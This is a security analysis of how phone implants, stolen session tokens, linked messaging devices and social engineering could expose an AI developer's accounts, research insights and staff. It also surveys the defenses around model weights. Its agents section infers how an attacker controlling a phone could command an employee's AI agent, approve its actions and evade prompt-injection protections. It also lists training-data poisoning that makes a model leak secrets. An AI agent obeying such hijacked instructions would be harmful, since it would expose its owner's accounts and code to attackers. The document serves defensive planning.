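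An attacker who steals a fixed-length session at a random moment gets half of its length on average, which is six hours of a 12-hour session or 15 days of a 30-day one. A limit on inactivity is easier to get around, since the attacker can keep the session active by sending a request every few minutes.

### A token that worked on another machine

Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, demonstrated this kind of theft in 2019 with an iPhone implant that attackers had been spreading through hacked websites. Ian Beer, a researcher on the team, ran the implant on his own iPhone 8 and wrote a server for it to connect to. The attackers had given the implant permission to read every app's keychain entries, and it uploaded the keychain soon after it started.

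One entry was a token that lets Google's iPhone apps share a single login. Beer put it into a web request on a separate machine, and his Gmail inbox loaded without a password or second factor. Beer points out that attackers could use such tokens to keep access to the Google account after the implant stops running.

The implant had already copied the messages that the Gmail app stored on the phone. The token gave access to mail that was only on Google's servers, and it would have given access to new mail for as long as it remained valid. The test didn't show how long that would have been. The implant also uploaded everything without encryption, so anyone watching the network between the phone and the attackers' server could have copied the same tokens.

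Beer's phone ran iOS 12, and Google may handle these tokens differently now. But TriangleDB and GHOSTBLADE, which are much newer, also collect the keychain, so their developers presumably still found it worth having.

### Tying a session to one device

Google has since tried to make stolen cookies useless. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain that malware on a computer can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, and that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system. Services used to rely on noticing suspicious behavior after a theft, which persistent attackers could often avoid. Device Bound Session Credentials work differently:

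1. At login, Chrome creates a key pair in the computer's secure hardware and gives the website the public key.
2. The website issues a cookie that expires soon.
3. To get the next cookie, Chrome has to prove that it has the private key.
4. A thief who copied the cookie can't provide that proof, so the stolen session ends when the cookie expires.

Google says theft of the sessions this protects has fallen significantly, but gives no figure. Malware running on the infected machine could presumably still use the session from there, just as it can use other keys in secure hardware.

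The protection became publicly available in April 2026 for Chrome on Windows, with macOS to follow. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that it was on by default for all customers of Workspace, Google's office suite, and available to personal accounts, again in Chrome on Windows. *Intent to Ship*, a notice from Chrome's developers, lists other platforms they plan to cover, including Android but not the iPhone. None of these announcements puts the protection on a phone, so it does little about the tokens a phone implant would steal.

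Other websites must add support before their users benefit. Single sign-on, in which one login opens sessions in many work apps, is another gap, and Ackerman and colleagues were still working on a way to tie all those sessions to the original device key. A mobile app can bind its own tokens to a key in the phone's secure hardware without Chrome's help, but there is no good public count of how many work apps do this.

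A company can also check the circumstances of each request, such as the device and network it comes from. Google lets Workspace customers combine device-bound sessions with access rules based on the device. Okta offers a setting that makes an administrator log in again if the session moves to a different network operator. Such a rule should catch a copied token used from a rented server abroad.

Checking that requests come from the right device and network would probably not catch an attacker who sends them through the infected phone. Strict network rules are also awkward for phones, which switch between office Wi-Fi and the mobile network all day.

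Restarting or replacing the phone doesn't cancel a stolen token. The company has to end the employee's sessions on the server, and it can do that only once it suspects a theft.

### Mail, chat and documents

A phone with no way into the company's internal network can still hold tokens for services on the internet. LastPass, which makes a password manager, had a fairly typical arrangement in 2022. According to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), staff could get company email through Outlook on phones they had enrolled in management software. To enter the internal network remotely, they needed a company laptop, the company's VPN and a second factor.

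An implant on one of those phones would have given an attacker access to email but no direct connection to the network. LastPass could remotely wipe company data from a phone, but an attacker with a copied token could keep reading new messages unless LastPass also ended the session.

Tokens matter more for documents and chat than for mail the phone has already downloaded. A documents app may store only a few recent files, but its token can open whatever the service lets that employee read from a phone. A chat app's token might give access to years of searchable messages, even if the phone holds only last week's. How much the attacker gets depends on the employee's permissions and on whether the service allows the same access from a phone as from a managed laptop.

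Browser access to company services from an unmanaged device is harder to secure. ICO cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that a compromised device could give an attacker "relatively easy access" to the data on display and to stored security tokens. The center also warns that companies allowing such access have no technical control that reliably prevents data loss.

### Messaging accounts on a second device

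Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram let people use one account on several devices. An attacker who links their own device to an employee's account receives the employee's messages without having to keep an implant on the phone.

*Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025) describes how several groups aligned with Russia linked their own devices to Signal users' accounts. Linking a device normally means scanning a QR code with the phone, so one group altered Signal group-invitation pages to link the attacker's device instead of opening a chat group. Another imitated an app that the Ukrainian military uses to direct artillery. Russian forces also linked accounts on phones captured on the battlefield to the attackers' systems. Once an account is linked, new messages reach the victim and the attacker at the same time.

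Black's cases involved trickery or physical possession of the phone, not implants. An implant with control of the phone could plausibly set up a linked device too, unless the app required a face, fingerprint or passcode that the implant could not supply. No published analysis of the implants described earlier reports an implant doing this. If it worked, the attacker could remove the implant and keep reading messages, including those set to disappear later. Restarting the phone would not remove the link.

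Black says there is no central technical way to detect accounts compromised like this, so a company may not notice a linked device for a long time. The simplest check is for staff to review the app's list of linked devices and remove any they don't recognize.

If an engineer links Signal to a home computer, an attacker can read the same conversations by infecting either the phone or the computer. One Russian military intelligence group used a small Windows program to periodically copy recent messages from Signal's desktop app.

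### From a personal account into the company

Cisco, LastPass and Okta have each suffered a breach that involved an employee's personal account or computer. The attackers used kinds of secrets that a phone can also hold, though none of the breaches is known to have begun with a phone implant.

#### Cisco, 2022

In the attack that Cisco Talos (2022) describes, the attacker began by taking over an employee's personal Google account. The employee had saved their Cisco login in Chrome, which synced it to that account. The attacker then needed the employee to approve a push notification. Callers posing as support organizations persuaded the employee to accept one after trying for several days.

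That gave the attacker access to Cisco's VPN. They enrolled several devices of their own as second factors, obtained administrator rights and reached the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network. They copied login data for Cisco's staff from one of these servers. They also took the contents of a cloud storage folder, which Cisco Talos says were not sensitive.

Cisco reset passwords company-wide and found no evidence that the attacker had reached critical systems, such as those for product development. The attacker tried to return for weeks afterwards, mainly by guessing that people had changed only one character of their old passwords.

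The most important missing control appears to have been a check on the attacker's machine. Cisco Talos recommends restricting or blocking enrollment and access from unmanaged or unknown devices, and checking a device's security before it can use the VPN. With those rules, a correct password and one mistaken approval should not have been enough to get in.

#### LastPass, 2022

The LastPass breach took more steps, because the company kept the secrets that protected its customer backups in separate places. ICO's account runs as follows:

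1. An attacker compromised a software developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. These contained an encrypted key to the backups.
2. The attacker still needed a second key to decrypt the first, and an access key for the Amazon storage that held the backups. Only four senior engineers had the decryption key, which they kept in their work password vaults.
3. An attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four through a known flaw in Plex, a media streaming program, and installed a keystroke logger.
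4. The logger captured the engineer's master password. A stolen "trusted device" cookie then let the attacker bypass the second factor.
5. The same master password opened both the engineer's personal vault and the work vault, which contained the two missing keys.

The second-factor check worked as designed, but it left a cookie marking the device as already verified, and the attacker stole that cookie. The attacker also needed the master password, so the cookie was not a full session token. Computer Weekly quotes LastPass as saying that the logger recorded the master password after the engineer had authenticated with a second factor.

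Replacing secrets does little good while an attacker can read the place where staff keep the new ones. LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between August 16 and 18. On August 20, the attacker exported the engineer's work vault, which presumably held a current key. An automatic alert on October 15 went to a mailing list of mostly sister-company staff, and LastPass's security team didn't learn of it for 18 days.

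The LastPass attacker obtained email addresses for about 1.6 million people in the UK and the encrypted vaults of about 1.2 million. LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba (2023), says in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the stolen backups included vault data for all customers. They also included the secrets used to generate codes in LastPass's own authenticator app, and the attacker had the key to decrypt those secrets. The ICO found no evidence that anyone had decrypted the contents of the vaults. It fined LastPass's UK company £1,228,283.

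The ICO blamed LastPass for letting senior engineers open work vaults on personal devices that the company didn't manage, and for letting staff link their work and personal vaults under one master password. LastPass has since banned both practices. The ICO acknowledged that requiring company devices would not have removed the risk, since the first intrusion was on a company laptop.

#### Okta, 2023

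An Okta employee signed in to their personal Google profile in Chrome on a company-managed laptop, and the login for a service account was saved in that profile. A service account belongs to software rather than a person, and this one could view and update customers' support cases. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, concludes that the password most likely leaked when someone compromised the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

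Between September 28 and October 17, the attacker opened files belonging to 134 Okta customers. Some were recordings of browser traffic that customers had sent to Okta for troubleshooting, which can contain live session tokens. The attacker used such tokens to take over the Okta sessions of five customers. In November, Okta found that the attacker had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly all users of its support system.

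Cloudflare was among the companies the attacker targeted. Security keys had protected it a year earlier, but they don't stop someone who presents a token from an already open session. SC Media reports that Cloudflare and two other affected companies, 1Password and BeyondTrust, said they had not lost customer data.

1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta's investigators didn't spot the downloads behind it in their logs for 14 days. They were looking at records of people opening files through a support case. The attacker had used a separate Files tab, which produced a different kind of record, and Okta found those records only after BeyondTrust supplied a suspicious IP address.

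Okta has since set Chrome on its laptops to stop staff from signing in to the browser with a personal Google profile. This setting would have kept the password out of the personal account. Okta also introduced its network check on administrators' sessions in response to the breach.

#### What an implant could take from the same accounts

The attackers might have been able to start with a phone implant instead. Work passwords that Chrome syncs to a personal Google account may reach the employee's phone even if the employee never typed them there, as synced passkeys may, and an implant could look for them. The token Beer stole opened Gmail, but he did not test it on saved passwords, so a token alone is less certain to expose them.

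The LastPass method could also work on a phone in principle. An implant with a keystroke logger might capture the master password for a password manager app, and it could copy the app's files, which might contain something that marks the phone as trusted. This is an inference from what implants can do, and none of the three companies reported it.

Either way, the stolen password is much less useful if the company accepts it only from managed devices.

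### Agents that act from a phone

AI agents may let an attacker use accounts for which the phone holds no password or token. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are assistants that keep working between conversations. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a dot as a personal agent inside the ChatGPT app. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot works on its own computer and acts across the apps its owner has connected. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* lists tasks such as collecting data for a presentation, or writing and testing a change to an app.

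Dots can also sign in to websites, and since December 2, 2026, they have been able to use logins saved in ChatGPT's own password manager or in 1Password (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). The owner has to approve the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears its cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026).

A dot's owner can write rules for it, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Purchases need the owner's approval, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that waits for approval before it starts a refund request. Permissions determine when ChatGPT may read a connected account or act through it, but they can't override an employer's workspace policies, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version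 for large organizations, but administrators can opt out.

No public report describes an implant that controls an agent, so what follows is inference. The dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so an implant can't copy that browser's cookies from the phone. But the attacker might control the ChatGPT app, or copy the token that keeps the user logged in, and then give the dot instructions. If requests for approval appear in the same app, the attacker could perhaps approve them too. Push approvals have the same weakness, but here one approval may give access to an account for days.

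OpenAI's protections against hidden instructions on web pages might not help, because an attacker's instructions would appear to come from the owner. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes an optional setting, Advanced Account Security, with stronger sign-in and recovery. This should make it harder for a stranger to log in, but may do less to stop an attacker who is using the owner's phone.

An attacker could ask an employee's agent for everything about one project across email, documents and the calendar, which would be easier than copying a mailbox and searching it. A task the attacker sets up once might keep running after a restart removes the implant. The employer might also struggle to distinguish this activity from ordinary use, since the requests would come from the service the agent always uses.

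Coding agents probably matter most to an AI developer. An engineer who never opens source code on a phone might still use the phone to tell an agent to change and run code. If the agent can read a private repository and start jobs on company servers, anyone who controls the phone might do both without compromising the engineer's laptop. The damage would depend on which repositories and servers the agent's account can access, and on whether another person reviews its changes.

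The safest arrangement is to let staff follow an agent's progress on a phone but require them to approve anything sensitive on a managed laptop, ideally with a security key. Turning agents off in the company's ChatGPT workspace wouldn't stop an employee from connecting a work account to a personal subscription. To prevent that, the company has to restrict which outside apps can connect to its email, documents and code.

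## What conversations, messages and movements reveal

An attacker can get useful information from an implant without opening any company account. If a researcher explains a training method on a call, an attacker recording the call hears it too, and login controls don't prevent that. The phone also shows whom the researcher works with, where they are going and what worries them, which helps the attacker reach other people who know more.

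### Why research ideas leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that algorithmic insights are often small, widely useful and easy to pass on, which makes them both valuable and hard to protect. An insight's exposure depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model. An insight often exists in several forms, and a thief needs only one. A training recipe, for example, might be in code on a server, in a design document and in its developers' memories. A phone is unlikely to contain the code, but its owner may discuss the recipe near the phone, message colleagues about it or open the design document on the phone.

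Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Amodei was asking for government help against Chinese espionage, so he had a reason to pick a striking figure, and the article gives no example of such a secret.

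A breach at OpenAI is better evidence. In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, so staff discussion alone was enough to give away design details. The reports don't mention a phone or say what the details were worth, but an implant could plausibly collect the same kind of discussion from a work chat app.

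### How RAND's experts ranked the threats

In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed remotely. For each method of attack, they judged whether each of RAND's five classes of attacker could use it and whether a defender could counter it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no judgments into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the two sets to find where the proposed defenses were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases.

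The result is a list of 44 attack methods in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier report on model weights, and six are specific to insights:

- drawing information out of employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- getting it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
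- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights

Only the last is mainly a computing attack. The others depend on what people say, show or remember.

Phone implants are a form of surveillance through other devices, one of the 38 older methods. The attacker takes over a device near the research and uses its camera, microphone or screen to observe the work as it happens, without stealing any files. The device could be an employee's phone, laptop or headset, or equipment in a meeting room. An attacker who wants insights may need nothing more than this surveillance, but for stealing weights it is at most one step in a longer operation.

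The experts ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as the most serious category. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an agent hired. They also worried about employees accidentally revealing information in casual conversations and conference talks.

This ranking is the opinion of 20 people, mostly security specialists. Three were experts in human-intelligence attacks, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The published report describes the scores in general terms without listing them, so readers can't see how close phone surveillance came to bribery. The experts also disagreed about physical protection such as soundproofing. Those from intelligence mostly considered it essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the cost.

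### An hour of speech and a terabyte of weights

At 16 kilobits per second, a reasonable rate for a clear recording of a voice, an hour of speech comes to

16,000 × 3,600 / 8 = 7.2 million bytes, or 7.2 megabytes (MB)

A terabyte, a low figure for the weights of a frontier model, is a million megabytes. That is enough for about 139,000 hours of speech, or almost 16 years of someone talking day and night. The table shows how long a phone would take to send various amounts of data over a connection that uploads 10 megabits per second.

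| What the attacker sends | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-minute call | 3.6 MB | 3 seconds |
| An hour of speech | 7.2 MB | 6 seconds |
| Three hours of speech on each of 250 working days | 5.4 gigabytes | 72 minutes |
| One terabyte of weights | 1,000 gigabytes | 9.3 days |

The 30-minute call is included because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their scheme for sorting the experts' comments, describe an insight as something a person could share in a call of that length. A transcript would be smaller still, at less than a hundredth of the recording's size.

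A year of one employee's conversations would go unnoticed in a phone's ordinary traffic. The model weights would fill most phones' storage, and uploading them would take more than nine days without a break, which would stand out and drain the battery. The weights are also on the company's servers, and anyone who could copy them from there would probably have a better way to get them out than through a phone.

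Sorting the recordings is harder than sending them. Three hours of audio a day adds up to 750 hours a year from one employee, most of it useless. Intelligence services once needed people to listen to it all, but software can now transcribe speech and search the text for a project's name, so the work costs much less.

### What a thief still needs

A thief can learn how a competitor did something and still be unable to do it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, about 90 times as much. That hardware served other models too, but a thief who knew the recipe for V3 and had only $5.6 million would have run short of money the first time a training run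 went wrong.

Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, although they can learn from what the leading labs have done. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power, but says its evidence is limited.

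Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much a company's private techniques are worth. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In simplified form, their model is

score = computing power + release period + developer + remainder

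where each term stands for that factor's effect on the score. The release period captures techniques that the whole field shares, and the developer term captures whatever one company does better than others with the same computing power. Across all the models, the developer term explained 14–18% of the differences in performance. For the best models, computing power explained 80–90%. On these figures, a lab with little computing power couldn't steal its way to the frontier.

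An eavesdropper also misses much of the developer term, because it includes good datasets and skilled engineering, which nobody can hand over in a conversation. Even the company that owns a technique may struggle to repeat its best work. When Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer and period, those near the top of the range used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some of that gap probably reflects models built for special purposes, but some may reflect skill or luck that the company couldn't write down.

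Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, so a thief who would settle for a cheap, fairly capable model has more to gain from stealing techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods for improving a model after its main training, because a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites research finding that much algorithmic progress helps more as the developer uses more computing power. A thief who lacks the computing power to use an idea could still sell it to someone who has enough.

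A recorded meeting is more likely to reveal the idea behind a method than the details needed to reproduce it, though messages, photos of whiteboards and documents opened on the phone may supply some of the numbers. Knowledge of what doesn't work is easier to steal in full. The experts' discussions at RAND's workshop treated such knowledge as part of an insight. If a researcher complains over lunch that a month of experiments led nowhere, a competitor listening through the phone can avoid repeating them.

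An overheard idea is therefore most valuable to a large lab with its own researchers and plenty of computing power, or to a state that supports one. To a criminal group, the idea is worth only what such a lab or state would pay for it.

### How quickly an idea loses its value

Some insights give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, while others stay valuable for years. The field's average rate of progress gives a rough sense of scale. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, an insight that reduces the need by a factor of k is worth

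8 × log₂(k) months

of ordinary progress. A technique that cuts the need to a third is worth about 13 months, and one that cuts it by a third is worth less than five. Mertens and colleagues found a slightly faster pace than that between early 2023 and late 2024.

That head start ends when competitors get the same idea, which can happen quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before it answers), several labs produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI gives both examples and says that ideas spread through gossip, job changes and guesses from public information. Just learning that something is possible may persuade competitors to put more effort into it.

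Most of what goes into a leading model may already be common knowledge. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cataloged 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five of them. DeepSeek's true share may be even lower, because developers tend to cite their own work. But a catalog built from citations can't include techniques a company has kept secret, which are the ones an attacker would want.

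Comparisons of finished models also suggest leads are short. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at 8–10 months on private tests, which developers find harder to prepare for. Neither figure directly measures the spread of ideas, because developers can also catch up by training on the output of a competitor's model.

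How much an eavesdropper gains from an idea depends heavily on when they hear it. Suppose a lab uses a new technique for six months before releasing a model that reveals it, and competitors then need five months to copy it, so they have it 11 months after the lab discovered it. An attacker who overhears the idea on the first day, and also needs five months to make it work, has it six months before the other competitors. One who overhears it a week before the release gains a week. Any overheard details that shorten the five months of copying add to the attacker's lead.

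Continuous access therefore matters more here than for stealing passwords, because a researcher may explain a new method properly only once or twice. An implant that copies the phone's data a single time could still capture the idea from old messages, though perhaps months after it was new.

### What one phone reveals when staff know less

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing research into separate areas and giving people only what they need from each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. Their example doesn't include a phone implant, but one is easy to add.

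With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. An implant on any of their phones could collect it if the phone has the chat app. At security level 2, the recipe's owners send Dr. Chen a summary of what she needs to know, so an implant on her phone gets only the summary. At level 3, the areas have code names, somebody has to authorize the transfer, and software monitors for unusual requests. At level 4, each copy of an important document carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient.

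The first step provides most of the protection against a phone implant, and it requires little more than self-restraint from the company. The attacker has to infect the phone of someone on the right team, and another phone for each additional area, risking discovery each time. Monitoring helps less, because recording a conversation leaves no trace in the company's systems. Marked documents don't help at all if the attacker learned the idea by listening. This is one reason the higher levels also restrict where people may discuss their work and which devices they may have with them.

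Compartments hinder research because scientists often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A company that stops them from talking to each other may lose more than it would to theft. The experts in RAND's study generally agreed that strict measures were effective but expensive, and differed over whether a particular company's secrets justified them.

### Finding the people who matter

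Even if a compromised phone holds little of value, an attacker can use it to work out whose phone to target next. Calendar invitations show who attends which meetings, group chats show who answers the difficult questions, and call logs show who people call when something breaks. An assistant or recruiter may know nothing about training methods but know better than most researchers who works on what. Code names offer some protection, but a list of the 12 people who meet every Tuesday about a project is useful even to an attacker who doesn't know what the project's name refers to.

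Travel plans are valuable because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, researchers are easier to reach away from the office. At conferences, they expect strangers to ask technical questions. Border officials may inspect their devices, and capable intelligence services can get at laptops left in hotel rooms. The attacker learns when and where to try from a flight confirmation and a hotel booking, and can see from the phone's location when the owner has gone out to dinner. A company can reduce this risk by giving travelers clean laptops with little on them.

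Phones also hold most of what an attacker would want to know about a person's state of mind. Bank alerts and messages about overdue payments reveal debts. A researcher unhappy at work may tell a partner or friend long before telling a manager, and someone about to leave is probably exchanging messages with recruiters. Employers see little of this, and most would have no right to look.

### Impersonation

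An attacker can use stolen messages to pose as someone the target trusts. With an implant, a caller like the one in the Retool attack would also know that a manager is on a plane and can't confirm a request, or that a colleague promised to send a document on Thursday and hasn't sent it yet.

Researchers may be easier to deceive than people in more secretive jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that research culture values openness, so a request for technical help seems normal, and that the complexity of AI systems gives an attacker many believable reasons to ask. Remote work also makes deception easier, because people have fewer chances to ask a colleague in passing whether they sent an email.

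An attacker can use impersonation to learn a lot from a phone that holds little. If the infected phone belongs to someone outside a secret project, the attacker can pose as that person and ask a member of the project for a summary. If the project member calls back to confirm, the call goes to the infected phone, so a video call between managed laptops is safer.

### Recruitment and extortion

Espionage cases show how much motives vary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst recruited by a foreign service because of her political views; Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for money; and US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for allegedly passing information to China in exchange for bribes. None of these cases depended on a phone implant, but a recruiter who had read the person's messages beforehand would have known which approach to try.

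A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose one in 50 employees with access to a secret would sell it. An attacker who approaches them at random will be refused 49 times on average before somebody agrees, and anyone who refuses might report the approach. If phone data lets the attacker pick out a group in which one in five would agree, the average falls to four refusals. The proportions are invented, but an attacker who chooses well does have to make far fewer risky approaches.

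The implant may also show what an employee does after turning down an offer. They might message a manager, search for the security team's number or tell no one. An attacker who can see this knows whether to disappear or try again. Staff should therefore be able to report an approach in person or from a managed laptop, and security teams should tell them not to report it from the phone on which they received it.

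People who are leaving deserve particular attention because they take their knowledge with them, and some don't realize which parts are secret. An attacker who learns from a phone that a researcher is job-hunting could pose as an employer and ask detailed questions in an interview, with no need for bribes or threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies remind departing staff of their obligations, but the interviews may be over before that reminder comes.

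Extortion requires a secret that the victim would make concessions to protect. If the phone doesn't contain one, the attacker may be able to create one. A well-known method is to persuade someone to do a small, apparently harmless favor, then tell them it was a serious breach and threaten to report them. If the phone's messages showed that the person had already bent a rule, the attacker wouldn't need to ask for the favor.

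Public evidence of private blackmail with spyware material is scarce, partly because neither side has much reason to talk about it. There is better evidence of such material being used to discredit people. Citizen Lab found repeated Pegasus infections in 2019 on the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish opposition politician who was running an election campaign at the time. During the campaign, state television broadcast doctored versions of text messages taken from his phone. The case shows that people with access to stolen messages will use them against their owner, and will alter them if the originals aren't damaging enough, but it doesn't show that extortion works, because the smear was public.

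An employer can't prevent its staff from having secrets, but it can make those secrets less useful to a blackmailer. People are more likely to report a threat if they believe the company will help them and won't fire them for what the attacker has found, so a company that punishes every admission strengthens the attacker's hold over its staff.

### Security incidents, negotiations and policy

Staff phones can reveal trouble that a company has kept to itself. OpenAI's executives told employees about the 2023 breach at a staff meeting that April and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Until the news came out in July 2024, about 15 months later, an implant on an employee's phone could have revealed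 the breach through a recording of the meeting or the messages people exchanged afterwards.

During an incident, security staff often coordinate by phone, especially at night. An attacker who can follow their discussion learns which machines they suspect, what evidence they have found and when they plan to shut off access. The attacker can then delete traces or move to another account before that happens. A response team that suspects its phones are compromised should coordinate on devices it has good reason to trust, and should have a few ready beforehand.

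An attacker who reads a message about a system that can't get a security patch until next week learns both what to attack and how long the opportunity will last.

Legal and policy plans can be very valuable even when they contain no technology. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers hid microphones in East Timor's cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating over oil. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the operation as an example of surveillance inside a building and say it gave Australia an unfair advantage in agreements worth billions of dollars. The agents had to enter the building to plant the microphones, but an infected phone carried in by a minister could have recorded the same discussions.

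An AI developer has comparable secrets, such as the most it would pay for a supply of chips, the terms on which it would settle a lawsuit, or which parts of a proposed law it would accept. These secrets lose their value on a fixed date, when the parties sign or the legislature votes, so an attacker may need only a few weeks of access. The operators who infected phones at Centro PRODH in Mexico seem to have timed the infections similarly.

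The phones that matter here belong to executives, lawyers and policy staff, who travel often, do much of their work in calls and messages, and may have no access to research systems. A company that gives its strictest phone protection only to people who can reach the model weights would leave this group out.

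## Whether a path runs from the phone to the model weights

A frontier model's weights are on servers that no phone needs to contact, so an attacker who controls a staff member's phone still has to get into other machines to steal the weights. An implant can help a little, for example by showing who has access. But a well-defended developer has several barriers in the way, most of which don't depend on the phone.

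### The barriers in front of the weights

RAND's benchmark for protecting model weights already requires a developer at level 2 to store them only on servers, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so an attacker who gets from a phone to an engineer's laptop won't find the weights there. RAND points out that the developer can't easily isolate those servers, because customers expect to use the model online at any hour. But most staff can reach the model only through an interface, so an attacker who took over a researcher's account could query the model but not copy its weights.

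Staff can connect to these systems only from managed laptops, which run only software on an approved list. If an attacker uses a phone to put a program on a laptop, the program won't start, so the attacker needs a flaw in approved software instead.

In a separated network, machines in one part can contact another part only through a checkpoint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this at level 3, both for traffic from outside and between internal machines. A phone on the staff Wi-Fi then can't contact the training servers, and an infected laptop has only the few connections its owner needs.

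With short-lived privileges, nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive systems. An engineer requests access for a particular job and loses it soon afterwards. Someone who needs it for two hours a week has it about 1% of the time, so an attacker who copies their credentials at a random moment will probably find nothing that opens those systems. Watching for weeks may show the attacker when the engineer has access, but the attacker still has to get into the laptop at the right time.

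For many developers, the most sensitive step is access to the weights, and requiring two people to approve it means that one compromised employee isn't enough. An implant could help an attacker a little here too, since an engineer's messages may show which colleague approves requests without asking questions. If people approve requests on their phones, an attacker with implants on two phones might supply both approvals. Both people should therefore use managed laptops and security keys to approve requests.

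Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. The time a theft takes is

size of the file / amount the attacker can send per day without being noticed

Stealing a terabyte of weights takes 1,000 days if the limit on outbound data is one gigabyte a day, but ten days if it is 100 gigabytes, so the limit has to be strict. Even at one gigabyte a day, a one-megabyte design document gets out in less than 90 seconds.

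Ordinary encryption protects a stored file but not the working copy a server needs to run the model. In confidential computing, also called encryption in use, the chip keeps that copy encrypted in memory and gives the key only to software that has passed a check. This would make the weights much harder to read for an attacker who took over the server's operating system.

These barriers are strongest when they fail independently. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three barriers, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if one administrator's account controls all three, the attacker needs only that account, and the chance rises to 10%. The phones of IT administrators therefore deserve as much attention as those of senior researchers.

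### What Anthropic has done and what it plans

Anthropic has published enough about its security to separate the controls it says it has from those it is still working on. Its page of updates to the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a list of security plans from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the measures were already in place by then. The plans included ending permanent access to weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders and sweeping offices for hidden surveillance devices. When Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3 in 2025, it reported that it had introduced two-person approval, approved-software lists and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data.

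Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has the newest list of controls. A security blogger's commentary, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the ten controls. Anthropic (2026) describes its plans in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which it revised on October 19.

| Control | Status according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Current control |
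| Limits on outgoing data | Current control |
| Security keys, authorized devices and approved software only | Current controls |
| New login every hour for privileged cloud accounts | Current control |
| Separated networks and central monitoring | Current controls |
| Isolated environments for research and for running models | Prototype built; first controls going into production |
| Central records of all critical AI development, checked by AI | Goal for January 1, 2027 |
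| Wider hardening, including the physical security of data centers | Goal for July 1, 2027 |
| Encryption in use throughout research and development | Feasibility study proposed in February 2026 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap. The study was one of several candidate projects, and Anthropic began two others instead. That doesn't rule out the company using confidential computing in some places already.

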